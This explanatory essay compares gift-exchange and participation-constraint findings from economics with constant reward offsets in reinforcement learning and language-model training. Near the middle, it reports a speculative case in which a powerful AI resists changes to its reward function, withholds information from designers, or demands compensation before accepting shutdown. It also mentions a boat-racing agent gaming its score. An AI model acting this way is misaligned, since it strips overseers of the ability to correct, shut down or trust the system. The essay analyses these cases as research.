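Workers on a fixed wage chose more effort than the theory predicts, and they chose more when the wage was higher. Under the output contract, a worker who chose the lowest effort gave up 5 and reduced the employer's profit from 82 to 10.5. Kuang and Moser interpret this as workers reciprocating a stingy contract by punishing the employer. Employers still made much more money under the output contract than under gift exchange.

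The difference shrank when employers could choose which contract to offer. Over twelve rounds, workers rejected the output contract 40% of the time, even though rejecting it left them with nothing, and employers' average profit from it fell to 29. Gift exchange also weakened. The average fixed wage was 40, workers chose the lowest effort 63% of the time, and employers earned 16.

In a third experiment, employers could also offer a hybrid contract, which paid 15 for less than full effort but let the employer choose the wage for full effort. They offered an average of 58 for full effort, when they needed to offer only 38. Workers chose full effort 79% of the time, compared with 48% under the ordinary output contract. By the last round, 95% of employers offered the hybrid. This is weaker evidence for gifts than the fixed-wage results, because the extra 20 went only to workers who made full effort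 and so also strengthened the financial incentive.

### Gifts outside the laboratory

In laboratory experiments, workers choose their effort by writing down a number, and a session lasts about an hour. In *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work*, Gneezy and List (2006) tested whether people behave the same way in a real job. They hired 19 students to enter library books into a database for six hours at \$12 an hour. Just before work began, they told nine of them that the pay would be \$20 an hour. They reminded everyone that the job was a one-off, so that hopes of being rehired wouldn't affect the result.

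In the first 90 minutes, the students with the raise entered an average of 51.7 books and the others 40.7. In the last 90 minutes, the averages were 40.3 and 39.6. Over the whole day, the raise increased the wage bill by 67% and output by about 10%, so each dollar paid for 1.5 books instead of 2.25.

The second experiment, with 23 students who collected donations door to door, had a similar result. Those who unexpectedly received \$20 an hour instead of \$10 raised \$11.00 an hour before lunch, compared with \$6.40 for the others. After lunch the two groups raised \$7.03 and \$6.63. Thirteen of the students returned the next morning, when tiredness was a less likely explanation, and the nine with the higher wage raised about \$6.50 an hour, compared with about \$8.50 for the other four. Gneezy and List acknowledge that these samples are very small, and the early differences reach significance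 in tests that look only for an increase.

Later work has not settled how large the effect is. *Gift Exchange in the Workplace* (2018) describes the field evidence as contradictory and lists eight possible reasons, including small samples, raises too small to notice, fatigue and workers' hopes of further employment. It addressed these problems in an experiment with data-entry workers. They did not work harder after a fixed raise but did respond to a piece rate. The workers who were generous in later laboratory games were not the ones who had responded to the raise with more effort.

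Herbst's surprise raise for online typists also had no significant effect, even though the whole task was shorter than the period when Gneezy and List's students worked harder. Doubling the Indonesian teachers' salaries did not measurably increase their effort either.

Publication bias may have exaggerated the effect of pay in general. In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues combined 1,568 estimates of how financial incentives affect performance and, after correcting for this bias, found zero or tiny effects in field experiments. Their analysis covers incentives of all kinds, so it does not directly test gift exchange. Overall, the field evidence suggests that an unconditional raise may briefly increase effort in some jobs but is unlikely to pay for itself through effort alone.

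### Why the update contains no gratitude

A reinforcement learner in Kuang and Moser's fixed-wage game would behave like the textbook selfish worker. Suppose the state includes the wage, and the reward is the wage minus the cost of effort, with no term for the employer's profit. At a wage of 20, the lowest effort earns 20 and full effort earns 2. At a wage of 58, they earn 58 and 40. The gap is 18 in both cases, so the policy gradient favours the lowest effort equally strongly. Under the output contract, full effort earns 20 and the lowest effort earns 15, so a learner that tried every option often enough would settle on full effort. The students chose the lowest effort in a fifth of their decisions under that contract.

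Changing when a fixed bonus arrives doesn't make the learner work harder either. If the developer gives the bonus before the agent acts, it is not part of the return from any later action. If the bonus comes at the end regardless of what the agent did, it is a per-episode constant, and its expected contribution to the update is zero. A developer could make the reward rise with the employer's profit, and more steeply after a generous wage. The learner would then behave as if it were returning a favour, but it would be responding to a reward for performance.

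A language model might have learned from human writing to be more helpful to someone who promises a tip. It would be responding to the words in the prompt, which a constant added to the training reward doesn't change.

### Wealth

Extra fixed pay can also reduce effort, as it did for the machine repairer in Holmstrom's example. Suppose a worker's utility from money is the square root of the amount. A payment of 9 then adds 3 units of utility for a worker with no other money, but only $\sqrt{109} - \sqrt{100} = 0.44$ for one who already receives base pay of 100. If the effort of earning that payment lowers utility by 1 unit, only the first worker benefits from doing the task.

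Short experiments can hardly detect a wealth effect. Five minutes at \$21 an hour comes to \$1.75, which doesn't change anyone's wealth. Doubling a teacher's salary does change the teacher's wealth, so the Indonesian students' unchanged results are some evidence against a large wealth effect, at least in teaching.

A learner that maximises a plain sum of rewards gains 9 from a reward of 9 whether it has already collected 0 or 100. If the developer trained it to maximise another function of the total, such as the square root, its choices would show wealth effects, meaning they would depend on how much it had already collected. The exponential function is an exception, so a constant dropped out of the gradient of FRPO's objective, which puts extra weight on bad outcomes. That objective has the same form as the certainty equivalent of a worker with constant absolute risk aversion, whose choices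 also don't depend on base pay.

Limiting the size of rewards can have a similar but cruder effect. If the training software lowers every reward above 10 to 10, adding 10 to rewards of 0 and 1 turns both into 10, so the agent can't learn from them which action is better.

### Past wages as a standard

People may also judge a wage against what they have earned before. Gneezy and List suggest that the extra effort faded because the students, who at first compared \$20 with the \$12 they had expected, came to see \$20 as normal after a few hours. They also cite interviews by the economist Truman Bewley, in which managers said they avoided wage cuts during recessions for fear of damaging morale and later performance. Bewley found a much weaker link between raises and productivity, so paying people less than they are used to may affect their effort more than paying them more.

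In Bihary and colleagues' model, a worker's demand, meaning the least pay they will accept, depends on past pay, and a rate $\kappa$ determines how fast old earnings lose their weight. With $\kappa = 0.5$ a month, an idle worker's demand halves in about six weeks. The employer's long-run profit is highest at an intermediate $\kappa$, because a worker with a long memory keeps old demands and one with a short memory changes them too unpredictably. Bihary and colleagues don't test the model on real workers.

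The closest equivalent in reinforcement learning is a baseline equal to a running average of past rewards. If the average moves a tenth of the way towards each new reward and the developer suddenly adds 10 to every reward, the first update is too large by 10, the next by 9 and the one after by 8.1. After 22 trials the excess is below 1, so the effect of the raise fades much as it did for Gneezy and List's students.

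The students entered more books when their pay went up, but during those trials a learner with a running average becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done, even if that was the lazy action.

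## Whether a trained agent has a participation constraint

A worker who finds the base pay too low can turn the job down, so an employer who wants that worker has to offer more. An agent in training usually can't refuse. The training program changes its parameters whether or not it would have agreed to the task. The reward is a number, which the developer can make as large as they like for free, and the update formula has no term for what the agent could get elsewhere. A constant offset therefore usually has no participation constraint to satisfy, so it can affect only how the agent learns and how long episodes last. There are exceptions, and in some of them a constant offset serves the same purpose as base pay.

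### Declining a task and being scored for it

Suppose a language model can answer a question or decline it. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1, and declining 0. On a question that the model gets right 20% of the time, answering has an expected score of −0.6, so the best policy is to decline. If the developer adds 10 to every score, declining is still best, because answering has an expected score of 9.4 and declining scores 10. But if the developer adds a constant only to answers, right or wrong, answering becomes the best policy once the constant is above 0.6.

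That condition has the same form as a participation constraint, with the score for declining as the outside option. A higher salary attracts applicants because only people who take the job receive it. A per-episode constant is added to the reward for every sample, including refusals, so it doesn't raise the score for accepting relative to declining.

The resemblance is limited to which policy is best and doesn't extend to how the model comes to follow it. A worker who declines a contract isn't bound by it, but when the model declines to answer, the training program scores the refusal with the other samples and uses it in the update. If answers earn an extra 2, refusals score below average and become rarer. The developer ends up with a model that answers, and training never requires the original model to accept the terms.

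The developer also controls the outside option. Changing the score for declining from 0 to −1 gives the same best policy as adding 1 to the score of every answer. An employer can't make unemployment worse for one applicant to avoid paying a higher wage.

An employer keeps base pay as low as the worker will accept, but a developer loses nothing by adding 10 to a reward, so the developer has no reason to keep the reward to a minimum.

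Base pay can affect an agent's work if it is a real resource. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes software that gives a long-running AI assistant a base budget and a bonus for verified work, both in computing credits. The operator pays for the credits the assistant spends. Unlike a constant added to a training reward, the credits let the assistant reason for longer or call a more expensive model, so a larger base budget could improve its work even if its incentives stayed the same.

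### Who supplies the goal

A participation constraint only makes sense for someone who has other uses for their time. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an incomplete contract, which doesn't cover every situation. The paper points out that human workers bring their own preferences to a contract, while an AI agent's goal comes from its designer, so in principle the agent and designer have nothing to bargain over.

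The stated reward usually differs from what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. It went round in circles hitting targets and never finished the race. The system could not refuse to race, so the conflict was only over which actions to take, which is the subject of the incentive constraint.

Contract theory describes a use of fixed pay that has no equivalent in training. Holmstrom and Milgrom argued in 1991 that a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than a bonus for test scores, because the bonus would draw effort away from things that tests don't measure. This works because teachers on a fixed salary still teach. If a reinforcement learner received the same reward for everything it did in a lesson of fixed length, its expected update would be zero, and it would learn nothing about teaching.

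Fixed pay can also help enforce the unwritten terms of a contract. In another of their examples, a worker paid per box to carry boxes across a room walks around a vase in her way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she might have to pay for a broken one, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase. A positive per-step constant could make the robot careful, as a good salary does for a worker who might be fired, but only if the developer ended the episode whenever a vase broke. A developer who had thought of that could penalise broken vases directly.

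Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield foresee a case in which an AI system would have something like a participation constraint. If a powerful system could resist changes to its reward function, people might have to "buy out" the old reward, as one party to a contract must pay the other to accept new terms. Such a system might also withhold information from its designers to protect its current reward function. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this part of their analysis speculative.

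If a developer had to compensate a system for accepting a shutdown, the level of the reward would matter. Suppose the system expects a discounted total of 50 from continuing under its present reward and 0 after a shutdown. It would need at least 50 in compensation to accept. If the developer had added 1 to the reward at every step, with a discount factor of 0.99, that minimum would be 150. But if the developer were replacing one reward function with another and keeping the system running, a constant included in both would cancel.

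All this assumes that a trained system pursues its reward, which is disputed. Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the resulting network need not pursue reward or even represent it. On this account, the constant is part of the procedure that shapes the agent rather than something the agent receives, so it is a mistake to ask whether the agent finds it sufficient. Some replies objected that certain systems, such as the game-playing program MuZero, choose actions by planning ahead with predicted rewards. Others argued that a capable model might learn how its training works and come to aim at reward because training reinforces that aim. Even if an agent did pursue reward, the constant would influence its choice only between options that differ in how much of the constant it would get.

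### A user who can only stay or leave

*Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2022) introduces a planning problem with a participation constraint at every step. A planner chooses all the actions, and an agent can only stay or leave. Each action gives the planner and the agent separate rewards. The agent leaves as soon as its expected total future reward falls below zero, where zero stands for the value of its best alternative after any cost of leaving. The paper's example is a cable company that offers a cheap introductory rate and raises it later. A user who foresees the increase may never sign up.

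Suppose a streaming service has a user for two steps and can show an advertisement on each. An advertisement earns the service 3 and costs the user 1 in annoyance, while an ad-free step earns the service nothing and is worth 1 to the user. There is no discounting. The service can show an advertisement on the first step and none on the second, because the user will put up with the advertisement to get the ad-free step. The reverse order fails because the user would enjoy the ad-free step and then leave.

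Now let the service pay the user. The table gives its best plan for each payment.

| Payment to the user | Expected advertisements | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 on each step | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 on each step | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 on the first step only | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 on the last step only | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The constant of 1 per step works like base pay. It makes a worse job acceptable, and any amount beyond what that requires only transfers money from the service to the user. It doesn't affect effort because the user makes none. The first-step payment has a smaller effect because the user has already collected it when the second step begins, so the service can show the second advertisement only half the time.

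If the user's reward is never negative, the user never wants to leave, and the problem becomes an ordinary planning problem. *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* assumes rewards between −1 and 1, so adding 1 per step to the user's reward would always keep it from being negative. If the planner lost nothing by adding that constant, as with a training reward, it would add it every time and the constraint would never matter.

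The constraint also makes planning harder. In an ordinary problem, some plan with a fixed action for each state is always optimal. With the constraint, the best plan may need to choose actions at random, as in the fourth row, and to remember what has happened, because the planner owes something to a user who has sat through an advertisement but not to one who has just arrived. Ideally, the planner would have a curve for each state showing the most it can earn for each amount of future utility it promises the agent. These curves can have exponentially many pieces, so the algorithm calculates only the points it needs.

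In reinforcement learning, the trained agent picks every action but may have no way to leave. Leaving is equivalent to an extra action that ends the process with no further reward. A learner with this "quit" action compares the value of continuing with the zero that follows termination, so adding a positive constant to the reward at each step makes it more willing to stay.

### Learners that work under contracts

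*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) models a setting in which the trained agent itself is paid. The agent's reward is its own gain or cost from an action plus a payment that depends on the outcome. A second learner, the principal, chooses the payments and receives the benefits of the work minus what it pays.

In one example, the agent can take an action that costs 0.8 and produces a good outcome 90% of the time, or a free action that does so 10% of the time. To get the agent to take the costly action, the principal needs to pay 1 for the good outcome. The costly action then earns the agent 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 on average, the same as the free one. Adding a fixed payment to both outcomes would cost the principal money without changing how the two actions compare. The agent has no separate right to refuse, but it doesn't need one here because payments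 can't be negative and the free action is always available.

A fixed payment affects the agent's incentives if the agent can influence which contract it gets next. Suppose the good outcome leads to a state where the principal pays 1 whatever the agent does, and the bad outcome leads to a state where the principal pays nothing. Without discounting, that later payment gives the agent as much reason to take the costly action as an immediate bonus of 1 for the good outcome would.

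Ivanov and colleagues also trained two agents to collect coins on a grid in 50-step episodes. Each agent earned 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other's, so both did better if they left each other's coins alone. The principal came close to the highest possible combined reward by paying the agents a little over 30% of it. A simpler scheme with the same budget, which paid out a constant proportion of the combined reward, did significantly worse. Since every episode had 50 steps and neither agent could leave, adding a constant to the reward at each step would not have changed which strategies were best.

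Ivanov and colleagues contrast their work with earlier work by Christoffersen and colleagues, in which one learner proposes a contract that redistributes rewards and the others can veto it. A fixed payment in such a contract could determine whether the others accept it. That payment would resemble base pay more closely than any constant in ordinary training does, because a learner that vetoed the contract wouldn't receive it.

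In *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the learner is the party that pays, an internet platform that has to find out which payments to content creators lead to good content. The creators bear the costs and plan several steps ahead, but the model doesn't let them quit. Wu and colleagues remark that limiting all costs and rewards to between 0 and 1 loses no generality, because one can shift and rescale them. That is true when every episode has the same number of steps and everyone stays to the end. If creators could quit, subtracting a constant from their costs might persuade some of them to stay.

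In *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026), the paid agent can refuse a contract, and it judges the offer by its own beliefs, which may be wrong. It rejects any contract it expects to be worth less than zero. This gives fixed pay a use it lacks in the other models. Suppose a job costs the agent 1 and succeeds 80% of the time, and the agent's only alternative is to refuse. If the agent believes the chance of success is 40%, it needs a success bonus of 2.5, which costs the employer 2 on average. A fixed payment of 1 would also be enough, and would cost the employer only 1, because its value to the agent doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs.

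The employer does better with a bonus when the agent is overconfident. If the real chance of success is 40% and the agent believes it is 80%, a bonus of 1.25 is enough and costs the employer 0.5 on average, half the agent's cost of doing the job. Yılmaz and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with three steps and randomly drawn costs and rewards. Agents with mistaken beliefs expected more than they received, and the employer did better than when both sides shared the same beliefs.

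### The company that supplies the model

When a customer pays for work by a language model, the party that can refuse the contract is usually a company. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies a business that sells answers in a specialist field. For each job, the business secretly chooses which model to run and how many tokens to use. The customer sees only the accuracy of the answers and pays the business a share of their value. The models that produce the answers aren't party to the contract.

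They measured how accuracy grows with tokens for several real models. For Llama 3.2 3B on a set of mathematics problems, the fitted curve is

$$\text{accuracy} = 82\left(1 - e^{-0.00473\,(x-177)}\right)$$

in percentage points, where $x$ is the number of tokens and accuracy is zero below 177. Suppose the customer values each percentage point at 1, each token costs the supplier 0.02, and this is the only model available. The customer then does best with a share of about 23%. The supplier spends about 490 tokens on a question and gets 63% right, which leaves the customer with about 49.

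Sreenivas and Larson show that a fixed payment would affect only whether the supplier takes the job, not the number of tokens or the choice of model. If the payment could be negative, the customer would pay the supplier the full value of the answers and charge the supplier a fixed fee. In the example, the supplier would spend about 800 tokens and get 78% of the answers right, and the customer could charge about 62. If limited liability rules out a negative payment, the best fixed payment is zero, as in the earlier example of a worker who can't pay the employer.

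The first 177 tokens cost 3.54 and don't improve accuracy, so the supplier needs a share of about 15% to recover that cost. If accuracy rose from the first token, 5% would be enough. At a share of 10%, the supplier would lose at least 2.4 on each question. Adding a fixed payment of 2.4 would make the contract worth signing, but it would give the supplier no reason to run the model, because the supplier could keep the whole payment without running it.

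A fixed payment could help if accepting the job meant reserving computers that would otherwise earn money. At the 23% share, the supplier makes about 4.6 per question. If the computers could earn 6 elsewhere, the customer could cover the difference with a fixed payment of 1.4. But raising the share to 25% would also be enough, and its net cost to the customer would be less than 0.2 once the value of better answers is included. Ghatak and Wahhaj's result for workers with limited liability therefore holds for this supplier too.

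Sreenivas and Larson also let a simple learning program play the supplier. When it could choose between the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2, it learned to switch to the larger one at a share of 41%, compared with 37% in theory. These runs had no fixed payment. Adding one would not change the correct switching point, but a learner with low starting estimates might take longer to find it.

### Pay described in a prompt

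A developer can also promise a language model payment, such as a tip, in its prompt. The promise is only an input to an already trained model and does not change its parameters. Usually no payment follows.

Su judges such promises by the principle that if two sets of incentives give an agent the same available actions and the same payoffs, its best action is the same under both. Under this principle, a promise in a prompt can work only by changing what the agent believes, or through the model's general sensitivity to wording.

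In an experiment with two models and 60 personal-assistant tasks (240 runs), incentive framing in the prompt had no detectable effect on success ($p = 0.62$). On the hardest group of tasks, however, a policy that allocated more computing power raised the success rate from 60% to 100% ($p = 0.008$), at 4.8 times the cost. At that cost, the extra computing power yields more successes per dollar only if the original success rate is below 1/4.8, or 21%.

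The result on prompts is weak evidence that incentive framing has no effect. Even if Su had divided all 240 runs equally between two kinds of prompt, the margin of error on the difference in success rates would be about 13 percentage points for rates near 50%. Su also compared incentive framing in general with no incentive framing, so the result can't show whether a promised salary works differently from a promised bonus.

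In Su's much larger simulation, bonuses paid on the agent's own claims of success barely changed the value of its work per unit of cost, which was 7.12 with the bonuses and 7.09 without. But Su programmed the simulated agent's responses to incentives, so the simulation doesn't test how language models respond to pay.

Stated payments can matter when they are part of the problem the model has to solve. Sreenivas and Larson replaced their learning program with a language model, whose prompt included the supplier's profit formula, the share on offer, the price of each model and the results of its last 20 decisions. They tested three language models with 31 to 70 billion parameters for 220 rounds each. All three chose the larger Llama more often when the share was higher, as a supplier should. Two of them chose it too often at low shares, and all three spent too few tokens.

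These models responded to pay as an accountant does when advising a client, and nothing suggests that they wanted the money themselves. A fixed fee in the prompt would have added the same amount to the profit from every choice, so a model that calculated correctly would have ignored it. If the prompt had also allowed the model to turn the job down, the fee could have decided the answer, because the supplier whose profit the model was calculating does have a participation constraint.

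### What a published reward function leaves out

Suppose a company publishes a reward function that gives its agent +1 for every step and 50 for finishing the task, which ends the episode. An outsider can't tell from this what the +1 does, even though it may look like a small wage for continuing, because its effect depends on settings that the reward function doesn't include. In the table, the agent can finish on any step.

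| Unpublished settings | Best policy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.9 | Finish at once | Finishing is worth 51, waiting forever 10 |
| Discount factor 0.99 | Never finish | Waiting forever is worth 100 |
| 0.99, with a 20-step limit that counts as a real ending | Finish on step 20 | This is worth 59.5 |
| 0.99, and the +1 continues until step 20 even after finishing | Finish at once | The agent gets the same constant either way |
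| 0.99, and the last +1 is replaced by 100 | Finish at once | The constant is worth 100 however long the episode lasts |
| 0.99, with the average reward subtracted | Finish at once | For an agent that has been waiting, the +1 becomes 0 |
| 0.9, with rewards capped at 1 | Never finish | Finishing earns no more than any other step |

Agents with the same published numbers can therefore finish immediately, delay until the last moment or never finish. This is an inference from the results on discounting, termination and centering, and none of these papers tested it on a company's system.

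To find out what the constant does, an outsider would need to know:

- where the developer adds it, and whether the software centres, scales or caps rewards afterwards;
- the discount factor;
- what ends an episode, and whether the agent can bring that about or prevent it;
- what value the algorithm gives to the state after an ending, and whether it treats a time limit as an ending;
- whether the constant also goes to an agent that declines the task or finishes early.

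These facts would determine which policy is best. Predicting what the agent learns before it reaches that policy would also require knowing the baseline, the step size, the starting estimates and the source of the training data.

Watching a trained agent run until the time limit may not show why it does so. It may be collecting the constant +1 reward, or it may never have discovered how to finish. The developer could tell these apart by training the agent again without the +1 and leaving everything else the same.
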